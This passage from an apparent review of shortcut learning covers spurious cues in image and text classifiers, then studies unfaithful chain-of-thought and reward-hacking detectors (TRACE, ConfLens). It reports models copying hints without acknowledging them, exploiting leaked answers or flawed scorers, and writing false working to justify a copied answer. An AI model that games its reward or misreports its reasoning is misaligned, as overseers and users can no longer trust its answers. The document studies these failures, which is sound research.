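One explanation is the training data. Ahmed and colleagues point out that ordinary training pairs every question with the right image, so the loss doesn't constrain what a model does without one. This is another case of underspecification, because "answer from the image" and "answer as if there were a suitable image" fit every training example equally well. More training on valid pairs can make the problem worse. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on valid questions alone, the share of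 questions with blank or wrong images that it answered as though the image were valid rose from 45% to 96%.

Their fix is to put the missing cases into the training data. Each question appears four times: with its own image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (another chest X-ray, say) and a wrong one of a different kind. For the last three, the correct response is to decline. Together with a preliminary stage that trains the model to match questions to images, this reduced the rate of mirage answers in all 15 training runs across ten models, from 45–88% to 3–18%. In the four runs with the Qwen model, the rate was near zero for blank images but still 24% for wrong images of the same kind. The trained models also refused some questions they should have answered. The four Qwen runs refused 3.5–25% of questions with valid images, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused the most.

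### Keeping the cue and changing the truth

None of this shows how a model uses an image when it has one. Lan and colleagues tested that with questions such as "Is there a baseball glove in the image?" When they deleted three quarters of the encoded image data, the accuracy of two models dropped by only about 3%. With no image, the accuracy of all seven models fell nearly to chance, so the models were using the images, though not necessarily the parts relevant to the question.

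The researchers then took pictures that did contain the object and either blacked out the object along its exact outline, covered the whole rectangle around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. Before the change, the models classified the object as present in 93% to 99% of cases. They still did so in 67% to 94% of cases when only the object was blacked out, and in 44% to 84% when the whole rectangle was covered.

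Those answers are wrong by the benchmark's standard but not obviously unreasonable. A black, glove-shaped patch on a catcher's hand is good evidence of a glove. A person might well say yes too, and Lan and colleagues didn't test any people on the altered pictures. Replacing the object is a stronger test because the picture then shows what is there instead. Six models still said yes in 27% to 63% of cases. LLaVA-1.5, an old model, had the highest rate, but three Qwen3 models still said yes in 27%, 34% and 35% of cases, and the smallest of the three had the lowest rate. Some of these answers could be right if a picture contained another object of the same kind as the one replaced.

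Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favoured its answer, as

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

The models' log-odds fell after every alteration, even when the answer stayed the same. Each change therefore affected the models, but the rest of the scene often outweighed it.

Unedited photographs can supply the same kind of contradiction. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) looks for real pictures that show a cue without the object. About 15% of the hummingbird pictures in ImageNet's training data clearly show a bird feeder, and many classifiers predict "hummingbird" for a picture of a feeder with no bird on it. The ordinary test wouldn't reveal this, because its pictures of feeders also show hummingbirds.

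Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such cues by splitting a network's score for each class into components that vary independently across the training pictures. For each promising component, they generated an image that activates it strongly and showed it beside the training pictures that activate it most. A person marked the component as spurious if all of these images mainly showed something other than the object. Screening the thousand classes took about 13 hours and identified 322 spurious components in 233 classes. For each of 100 of these components, they collected 75 photographs that show the cue without the object, and they named the dataset Spurious ImageNet.

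A classifier's score is its AUC, here the chance that it gives a higher hummingbird probability to a picture of a hummingbird than to a picture of the cue alone. A model that didn't depend on the cues would score 1. Networks trained only on standard ImageNet scored from 0.63 to 0.88, and several that had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored around 0.9. These figures measure performance on hard cases, because the test included a cue-only photograph only if at least two of four reference classifiers had already classified it as the missing object.

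The labels are also a problem because the standard thousand classes don't include "bird feeder". A classifier that has to choose one of them can't be right, and "hummingbird" may be the best choice. The AUC partly avoids this because it compares probabilities instead of requiring a label. The clearest cases are those where a correct label was available. Classifiers labeled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the classes, and labeled fountains "fireboat" because both have jets of water.

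Neuhaus and colleagues also tried removing the spurious components' positive contribution to the score. For one network, this raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the new errors were on pictures labelled "puck" or "balance beam" in which cropping had removed the object. The network had previously classified these correctly from the surroundings. If the intended task is to name the object in view, those correct answers were luck, but a person asked what a hockey photograph is likely to contain would also say a puck.

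In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) kept the object in the picture and changed its surroundings. They generated about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, and tested classifiers on pairings of breed and background that were absent from training. In the hardest version, the training pictures showed bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches and snow, and labradors and corgis only in mountains and deserts. In the test pictures, the two pairs of breeds swapped backgrounds. An ordinary ResNet18 classified 47% of these pictures correctly among the four breeds, and the best of the special training methods reached 58%. Every test picture contained a dog, so the classifiers had evidence that contradicted the background. Lynch and colleagues nonetheless agree with Neuhaus and colleagues that a context cue is harmful only when it can make a classifier predict a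 class without the object being present.

### Finding a cue and editing it out

All of these tests require somebody to know or notice the cue. UNMASK is a procedure that looks for cues in text automatically and then checks whether a particular classifier uses them:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
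2. The procedure repairs faulty code and merges duplicates. It then tests each pattern for a correlation with a label, allowing for the number of tests, and tests the survivors again on data it had set aside.
3. It finds real examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often there than on examples without the pattern, the pattern goes forward.
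4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The procedure measures how far the rewriting shifts the classifier's probability for the associated label.

Step 3 keeps the cue and looks at cases where the truth is different. Step 4 does the reverse, keeping the truth and removing the cue. Take the premise "The man is playing the guitar" and the hypothesis "The man is not asleep", which follows from it. A classifier that has learned that negation means contradiction may call this a contradiction. Rewriting the hypothesis as "The man is awake" preserves the relation and removes the negation. The shift is

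Δp = p(y | rewritten example) − p(y | original example)

where y is the label associated with the pattern, here "contradiction". If the classifier's probability of a contradiction falls from 0.40 to 0.10, Δp is −0.30. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a classifier exploits a pattern if the average shift is statistically significant and is a drop of more than about 0.03.

On MNLI, the procedure found ten patterns, including the negations and overlapping words that earlier researchers had identified by hand. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. Neither relied on the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", even though that pattern multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 10, far more than "never" does on its own. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not prove that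 a model relies on it, as Srikanth and Rudinger had also argued.

For film reviews, the procedure found words that correlated strongly with sentiment, but BERT exploited none of the 13 patterns that were common enough to test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words such as "delightful" express the sentiment that the labels record. A simpler explanation is that an edit that removes "delightful" but preserves the sentiment has to express it some other way, perhaps with "charming", so a classifier that depends entirely on such words will give the same answer. The result therefore rules out only dependence on one particular word.

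In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the original label, and an edit that removes one pattern usually changes something else too. When an example contains several patterns, the procedure removes them together by default, so the measured shift is an upper limit on what each contributes. The procedure also can't find cues, such as topic or style, that nobody can write as a short piece of code.

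### Texture or shape

The verdict on a model can depend as much on the test as on the model itself, as a long dispute over image classifiers shows. The elephant-skinned cat mentioned earlier comes from a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another and had networks and people classify the images. The networks mostly classified them by texture, and people by shape. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks, the standard design at the time, are biased towards texture.

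Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in that experiment. The "texture" also included colours and pieces of outline from the second object. It covered the background as well as the object, so the pictures contained more texture than shape. Participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

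Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in 800 ordinary pictures, instead of setting cues against each other. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The figures below are the share of original accuracy that remained.

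| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Smoothing the texture reduced the basic network's accuracy by a fifth, while breaking up local shape reduced it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training substantially reduces this dependence.

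The two experiments are less opposed than the papers' titles suggest, because they test different things. A conflict test shows which cue the network follows when cues disagree, while a suppression test shows which cue it needs to answer correctly. For example, a network that adds 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape would follow texture whenever the two conflict. But removing the texture from ordinary pictures wouldn't lower its accuracy, because the shape would still give the right answer.

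That can't be the full explanation, because shuffling leaves texture intact within each piece, and a network that could rely on texture should have done better. But shuffling suppressed shape more than smoothing suppressed texture. By the researchers' own measures, at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates a grid of artificial edges that were absent from the basic network's training. So the 28% is weaker evidence about local shape than it looks, though it is still hard to reconcile with a network that relies on texture alone.

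Burgert and colleagues also ran the test on networks that classify other kinds of images. Smoothing reduced accuracy much more for networks that classify aerial and satellite images than for those that classify ordinary photographs. Farmland and housing are largely patterns when seen from above, so the designers would probably want a network for that task to favor texture.

### When a cue should give way

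These experiments suggest that a sound inference from sparse evidence is one the model gives up when it sees information that counts against it. The model that picks "whales are mammals" without seeing the question is reasoning well if it changes its answer once the question requires a different one. A model that infers a glove from a baseball scene is doing what a person would do, unless it still infers a glove when the picture plainly shows the catcher holding something else. An inference from the last digit of a whole number meets this criterion trivially, because no other digit could count against it.

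Yielding to contrary evidence can mean becoming less confident without changing the answer. Suppose a baseball scene puts the odds of a glove at 19 to 1. If a blurred view of the catcher's hand is twice as likely without a glove as with one, the odds fall to 9.5 to 1 and "yes" is still the right answer, with a probability of about 0.90 instead of 0.95. If a clear view is 50 times as likely without a glove as with one, the odds fall to 19 to 50, a probability of 0.28, and the answer should be "no". In a test that records only the answers, the first case would look like a failure to yield. The margin Δ that Lan and colleagues measured suits the criterion better, although they report only that it fell, not how far it should have fallen.

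A model can also meet the criterion on every available picture and still be taking a shortcut. A pneumonia network might rely on the hospital's metal token only when the lungs are neither clearly healthy nor clearly diseased. At a new hospital, the token means something different. That fact is a defeater, but the network never receives it because it isn't in the X-ray. Only X-rays from other hospitals would expose the problem.

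A wrong answer is ambiguous too. A model that still says "glove" after the glove has been replaced may be relying too much on the scene, or it may be unable to recognize the new object, much as the CoinRun agent apparently couldn't represent the coin. One way to find out is to crop the picture to the new object and ask the model what it is. If the model can name the object in the crop but still reports a glove in the full picture, it didn't fail because it couldn't recognize the object.

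## Early answers in step-by-step reasoning

Researchers can withhold part of a model's own reasoning as well as part of its input. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model typically calculates that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

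Now suppose the prompt also contains the false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model may copy that total without mentioning the hint, so a reader would wrongly think the steps had produced the answer. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, which tested two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

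A model that takes its answer from a hint doesn't need most of the steps it writes, so its answer may be fixed within the first few lines. Two detection methods therefore treat an early answer as a sign of a shortcut.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, look for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its answers are scored instead of solving the problem. They assume that exploiting the flaw takes less work than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

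1. Let the model write its full reasoning.
2. Cut the reasoning off at successive points, from near the start to the end.
3. At each cut, force the model to answer at once, and record the average reward over several attempts.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.

If s is the share of the reasoning kept and R(s) is the average reward at that point, the score is

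TRACE = ∫₀¹ R(s) ds

Suppose the forced answers get no reward before some point s* and full reward after it. The area is then 1 − s*, so a response scores 0.9 if the model settles on its answer a tenth of the way through its reasoning, and later answers score lower. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the same model's average before training.

TRACE requires a way to score each forced answer. ConfLens, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, introduced in September 2026, measures the model's confidence instead. After each step, it makes the model begin its answer and examines the probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word):

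C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. C is zero when one token has all the probability and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. With four equally likely tokens, C is −1.39. If one of them has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, C is −0.17. ConfLens then takes the area under the curve of C over the course of the reasoning.

Both groups wanted examples of cheating, so they trained small models on mathematics and programming problems where the prompt leaked the answer or the scoring program accepted certain wrong answers.

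### How well the detectors work

In one test, TRACE had to separate the copied answers of a model that had learned to copy leaked answers from its genuine ones. The researchers used the F1 score, which is 1 if a detector flags every copied answer and no genuine ones. On mathematics, TRACE came close to 1.0, while a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off near 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1.

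Zhang and colleagues compared the two detectors on the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The figures below are AUCs, which here mean the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine answer.

| Source of the shortcut | ConfLens, maths | TRACE, maths | ConfLens, code | TRACE, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives a professor's answer | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.637 | 0.601 |
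| The prompt leaks the answer without comment | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.774 | 0.708 |
| The scoring program accepts certain wrong answers | 0.904 | 0.941 | 0.773 | 0.759 |

The paper gives 0.904 in one table and 0.928 in another for what appears to be the same measurement. The main advantage of ConfLens is speed, since it took 0.35 seconds per mathematics problem compared with 3.82 seconds for TRACE.

The weakest result, 0.637, means that ConfLens ranks a shortcut below a genuine answer more than a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers to programming problems, since the first token indicates less about a long answer. The definition of a shortcut may also lower the scores for the professor's hint. An answer counts as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. So if a model could have solved the problem but copied the professor,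 its answer counts as genuine, even though the model may have been confident from the first line.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the model whether its partial reasoning would lead to a correct answer. For mathematics, the AUCs were 0.283 to 0.467, so the model tended to express less confidence when it was taking a shortcut. They interpret this as the model hiding its confidence. The low ratings may instead have been accurate, since the model was told to judge whether the reasoning was sound, and reasoning written to fit a leaked answer often isn't.

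### Easy questions also produce early answers

A person who knows the capital of France doesn't need to reason towards it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it is still reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often identify the answer from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy began much lower and rose gradually.

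In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to the easier questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

Boppana and colleagues call such text *performative* because it reads like deliberation when the answer is already fixed. But the answers were mostly sound. The probes were well calibrated. On the easier questions, stopping the model once a probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On the harder questions, stopping at 80% confidence preserved the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens.

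These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly an early answer indicates a shortcut. Suppose the 215 responses, 41% of the total, came from ordinary recall, and every shortcut would produce the same steady confidence. The likelihood ratio in favour of a shortcut would be 1/0.41, or about 2.4. If one answer in a hundred were a shortcut, steady confidence from the start would raise the probability of a shortcut only from 1% to 2.4%.

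More capable models will also look more suspicious if early answers are treated as a sign of a shortcut. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could identify the final answer earlier in larger models, probably because those models know more. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that ChatGPT models could solve the great majority of puzzles designed to mislead quick intuition, even when they had to answer without explanation. Writing out the steps improved their results further.

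Continuing to write after settling on an answer also raises a model's TRACE score. Suppose two models each settle their answer after 200 tokens, but one stops writing at 250 and the other continues to 2,000. The first scores 0.2 because it settled 80% of the way through its reasoning, while the second scores 0.9 because it settled 10% of the way through. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring how much the score rises on clean problems, where there is nothing to exploit.

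An early answer may also rest on several steps that the model never wrote down. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on questions that require two facts, such as who the mother of a song's singer is. Some models first form an internal representation of the singer and then use it to find the mother. In other cases, a model links the song directly to the mother's name without representing the singer. Both routes can produce an answer before the first written step, but only the route through the singer would still work for a new combination of facts. In one experiment, accuracy dropped by nearly a factor of three after the researchers removed the direct links.

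An early answer is less worrying if the model can still change it. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a print statement in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90% after the model had gone through each option. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions and changed its answer. Stopping at 90% would have saved tokens but produced the wrong answer.

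### Deferring to an expert

In the professor condition, Zhang and colleagues put "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and the correct answer before each problem. They define a shortcut as a case where the model answers correctly with this help but would have failed without it.

Outside an experiment, relying on an expert is usually good practice. Suppose a model can solve 30% of such problems by itself, and professors get 95% of them right. To answer correctly, the model should copy the professor's answer unless it has found a specific mistake. Its confidence should jump as soon as it reads the professor's hint, because the hint is its best evidence.

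Whether copying is a shortcut therefore depends on the task. If a user only needs the correct number, the professor's opinion is legitimate evidence. But a user who wants to know whether the professor is right needs the model to derive the answer independently, because a copied answer adds no information to the professor's opinion. Training also calls for derivation, because developers reward correct answers to teach a model to solve problems that come without hints.

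In their mathematics experiments, both groups leaked the answer as the problem number. Relying on that number is more clearly a shortcut, because there is no reason to expect problem numbers to match answers outside the training set. The professor's hint is different because expertise is a reason to expect a correct answer, and this should also hold for new problems.

A model can be right to defer to someone else's answer and still misreport how it reached its own. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model had to work out how many mascots a girl owns. Its algebra led to the impossible equation 17/6 = 3/7. It then rounded 6.61 down to 6, wrote that 17/6 is approximately 3/7, and arrived at 60, the answer the professor had given. Like the descriptions of missing images, this working misrepresents the evidence behind the answer. If the model had credited the professor, its answer would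 have been just as accurate, and the user could have decided how far to trust it.

The professor in this experiment is never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a model would notice a bad hint. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced correct hints with wrong ones, their trained model failed. Following a wrong hint is understandable if the model can't solve the problem, but it is a worse sign if the model could have solved it unaided.

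### When skipping a step is a proof

Arithmetic makes it possible to calculate exactly when skipping a step is sound. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks to write out calculations with one intermediate step. In one version, the task is to compute

(a − b) × c modulo 38

which means the remainder after dividing by 38. The network first writes the result of the subtraction, d, and then multiplies it by c. The paper treats c = 0, c = 2 and c = 19 alike as shortcut features, because the answer is then supposedly very likely to be 0 whatever the subtraction gives.

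The three values are in fact very different. If every value of a − b from 0 to 37 is equally likely, the chances are as follows:

| Value of c | Chance that the answer is 0 | When the answer is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 in 38 | Always |
| 19 | 19 in 38 | When a − b is even |
| 2 | 2 in 38 | When a − b is 0 or 19 |

When c is 0, the answer can be proved without the subtraction because c alone determines it, just as in the earlier example the last digit alone determines whether a number is even. When c is 2, a network that answers 0 without subtracting is wrong 36 times out of 38.

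When c is 19, a network that answers 0 without looking at a and b is right about half the time. It could always be right without doing the subtraction by checking only whether a and b are both even or both odd, which uses very little of the input. If they are, their difference is even and the answer is 0. Otherwise the answer is 19.

The researchers tested whether a network uses its written step by replacing d with a random number and measuring how much the final answer changed. A network that doesn't use the step will give the same answer. The replacement had less effect on prompts with the three special values than on prompts in general, and the paper concludes that the networks were skipping the step because of the shortcut.

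But a network that always multiplied d by c correctly would show a difference in the same direction. If c is 0, the product is 0 whatever number replaces d. If c is 19, half of all replacements leave the product unchanged, and if c is 2, two in 38 do. With these three values equally common, such a network would keep its answer about 52% of the time, compared with about 8% across all 38 possible values of c. The test therefore can't distinguish skipping the step from using it correctly unless it accounts for these expected rates.

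The same paper describes a case in which ignoring the written step is the better inference. In its main experiment, which used a similar calculation modulo 97, the researchers introduced errors into 1% of the training prompts and 10% of the intermediate steps. The networks first learned to rely on the written step and got about 90% of answers right. After more training, they calculated directly from the prompt and got about 99% right. The paper correctly classifies this as unfaithful reasoning, because the written step no longer influences the answer, but the networks had switched to the more reliable evidence. Someone who needs readable reasoning would still object, because an error in the written step would no longer reveal anything about the answer.

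Networks trained on clean data relied on the written step. Working from the prompt would have been just as accurate, so Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to simplicity bias. Completing a half-finished calculation takes one operation, while working from the prompt takes two.

### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Longer reasoning can make a model's answers less accurate, which is some evidence that early answers are not generally shortcuts. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found tasks where this happens in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. The best predictor was hours of study, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions became less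 accurate.

The extra reasoning gave the model no new information about the students. It could produce plausible reasons why sleep or stress might matter, but it had no data on how much they did. When the prompt included 16 students with their actual grades, the model's predictions stayed closely tied to study hours however long it reasoned.

The effect varied by model. When Gema and colleagues asked for longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini became less accurate at predicting grades, but Qwen3-32B improved. When the models chose how long to reason, most showed no clear trend. The researchers also designed their tasks to find cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests.

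In another task, the researchers surrounded a trivial question, such as counting the fruits in "You have an apple and an orange", with irrelevant mathematics. They sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. This doesn't prove that the length caused the errors, because a confused model may write more. The evidence from Claude Opus 4 is stronger because the researchers varied how much reasoning they requested. As they requested more, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%.

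In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave models six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate. They report that chain-of-thought reasoning reduced the models' performance on three: learning statistical patterns implicitly, recognising images, and classifying items by a pattern that has exceptions. A good answer on these tasks may depend on many small regularities that are hard to put into words. A written chain of reasons can replace them with a few cues that are easy to name, so reasoning for longer can mean relying on sparser evidence.

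Results from 2026 are also mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped models understand what people mean in social situations but hurt them on some trick questions about wording and physics. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as checking for palindromes. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate with its reasoning mode off, while Gemma4-31B did about as well either way on most tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored above 99% on two of the tasks, but it always reasons, so there is no non-reasoning score to show whether reasoning was responsible.

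Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chain-of-thought prompting produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic, with much smaller or even negative effects elsewhere. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning, then declines. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews research that found the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

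*Free Energy Heuristics* gives a theoretical explanation for early answers that is similar to its defence of stopping early with cues. Further steps add information if a model can distinguish its reliable intermediate conclusions from its unreliable ones. Otherwise they add noise, and the model does best to commit to an answer after one or two steps. This fits the grades experiment, where examples made longer reasoning safe by showing which cues were reliable. An early answer can still be unsound, because the first step may rest on a bad cue.

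### Shortcuts that appear late

Long reasoning can also contain shortcuts. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what other people believe or intend. Models often started from the answer options and looked for a way to justify one of them. Making them reason before comparing their result with the options reduced the problem. On these questions, long reasoning was associated with failure, and a moderate amount worked best.

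*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that reasoning sometimes made an agent's web search worse. The agent formed a strong expectation before searching and then looked for confirmation, so the evidence it found was unlikely to correct its first guess. When it searched without reasoning, it sent a neutral query and found the answer.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model reaches the correct answer and then replaces it with a shortcut. They had trained the model on problems that leaked their answers, then gave it one without a leak. A school has 93 students, each taking mathematics, a foreign language or both. If 70 take mathematics and 54 take a language, how many take only mathematics? The model correctly worked out that 31 take both and 39 take only mathematics, and repeated the 39 several times. Then it wrote that the best answer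 "given the options typically provided" would be 28, although the problem had no options. A detector that looks only for early confidence could easily miss this, because the model abandoned its sound derivation in the last few lines.

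## What happens when training penalises reliance on few cues

If a model bases its answers on too little evidence, developers can use a *sparsity penalty*, which here means any change to the training method or data that discourages relying on few cues. (Statisticians often use the phrase for the opposite, a penalty that pushes a model towards fewer variables.) Some of these changes make models more reliable, but others lower accuracy or make the model rely on a different bad cue.

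### Kinds of penalty

| Method | How it acts | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature | Deletes the cue from every input, for example by blanking out the background | A way to find the cue in each input |
| Balancing the data | Adds or discards examples until the cue no longer predicts the label | Labels for the cue, or a way to spot easy examples |
| Penalising attention to marked regions | Raises the loss if the output reacts to those regions | Someone to mark the regions |
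| Dropping inputs at random | Hides random parts of each input, so the model can't count on any one part | Nothing extra |
| Reweighting examples | Counts examples that contradict the cue more heavily | A way to recognise those examples |

In the cow and camel example, 95 of the 100 cow pictures show grass, as do 5 of the 100 camel pictures. If reweighting counts each picture with an unusual background for its animal 19 times, grassy camels have a total weight of 5 × 19 = 95, the same as grassy cows. The likelihood ratio for grass is then 1, so a model can't reduce its loss by using grass alone.

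A penalty on marked regions changes the loss itself. One version minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σ mⱼ (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over the pixels of each training picture. Here mⱼ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other, the derivative measures how strongly the output reacts to that pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still get the same information from unmarked pixels. In the chest X-rays described earlier, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so marking only the metal token would probably change little.

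Of the five methods, only random dropping discourages reliance on few cues, whichever cues they are. The other four usually target a cue that somebody has already judged to be bad, or examples that look too easy. Random dropping helped Carter's networks on damaged images but not on ordinary new ones.

Developers can also write training tasks that an agent cannot solve from a single clue. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) does this for search agents, which answer questions by looking things up over many steps. If one clue fits only the right answer, the agent can skip most of the search, so the designers choose generic facts and word the clues less specifically. They also try to avoid sets of clues that a single source could confirm. An agent that stopped after one decisive clue would be reasoning soundly, but the designers remove such clues so that the agent practises longer searches.

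### When five cues are better than one

Suppose a model has five cues, each right 80% of the time, and they fail independently. A majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are:

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.942

Spreading reliance over all five therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 94.2%.

Now suppose that one cue is always right and the other four are all wrong together 20% of the time. A model that uses all five equally follows the majority, so it is right only 80% of the time. A model that uses only the reliable cue is always right, so a penalty that forces equal use lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points.

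Most real cues are probably in between. If a shared fault, such as bad lighting, makes all five cues fail in 10% of cases, and each cue fails independently in one ninth of the rest, each is still right 80% of the time and the majority is right about 89% of the time.

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 1 on one cue gives a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.2 on each of five cues gives a penalty of 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. If the five cues always agree in the training data, both choices fit equally well and the penalty favours spreading the weight. Spreading it is the right choice if the cues later fail independently and the wrong one if four of them fail together, but we can't tell from the training data which will happen.

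### Removing a feature that adds no information

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing a spurious feature can increase a model's error even if the feature contains nothing new. In their setting, the answer y is a weighted sum of core features z, and the spurious feature s is a different weighted sum of the same features, so someone who knew z and the correct weights would learn nothing about y from s.

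However, the model has fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in simple models. Their smallest example has two core features:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. A model without s puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, because the example provides no information about z₂. Its squared weights add up to 4. A model with s can fit the example with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which reduces the sum of squared weights to 2. It then predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂, so using s amounts to guessing that z₂ has a weight of α.

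The guess may be good or bad. In a new case with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the right answer is 4 and the model without s predicts 2. If α = 1, then s = 2 and the model with s predicts 3, which is closer. If α = −1, then s = 0 and it predicts 1, which is further away.

With a third core feature, the same model can estimate one feature's effect correctly and another's badly. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with a training example that again reveals only z₁. The model with s predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, which has the correct coefficient for z₂ but the wrong sign for z₃. Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in z₃.

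Balancing the data doesn't guarantee that removing the feature is safe. In another of their examples,

y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄

The two training examples are z = (1, 0, 0, 0), with y = 1, and z = (0, 1, 0, 0), with y = 0. In both, s = 1, so s has no relation to y, but the smallest weights that fit the examples still give s a weight of 1/3. On Khani and Liang's two test cases, where s is again 1, the model with s does worse than the model without it. But for z = (0, −2, 1, −4) and z = (−1, −1, 1, −4), which have the same values of s and y as those test cases, the model with s is exactly right and the model without it is off by 1 each time. Khani and Liang prove that, apart from a trivial case, the values of s and y alone can't determine whether removing s will help.

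Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose the answer in a training example is 2, and one core feature and two spurious features all equal 1. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each feature. If a developer deletes one spurious feature, the weights on the other two must add up to 2, so the remaining spurious feature's weight rises from 2/3 to 1.

### Earrings, lipstick and toxic comments

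Khani and Liang found similar effects in real data. They trained a small network on 1,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA to detect lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The last column shows a remedy they call robust self-training.

| People in the picture | Share of pictures | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Without it | With self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
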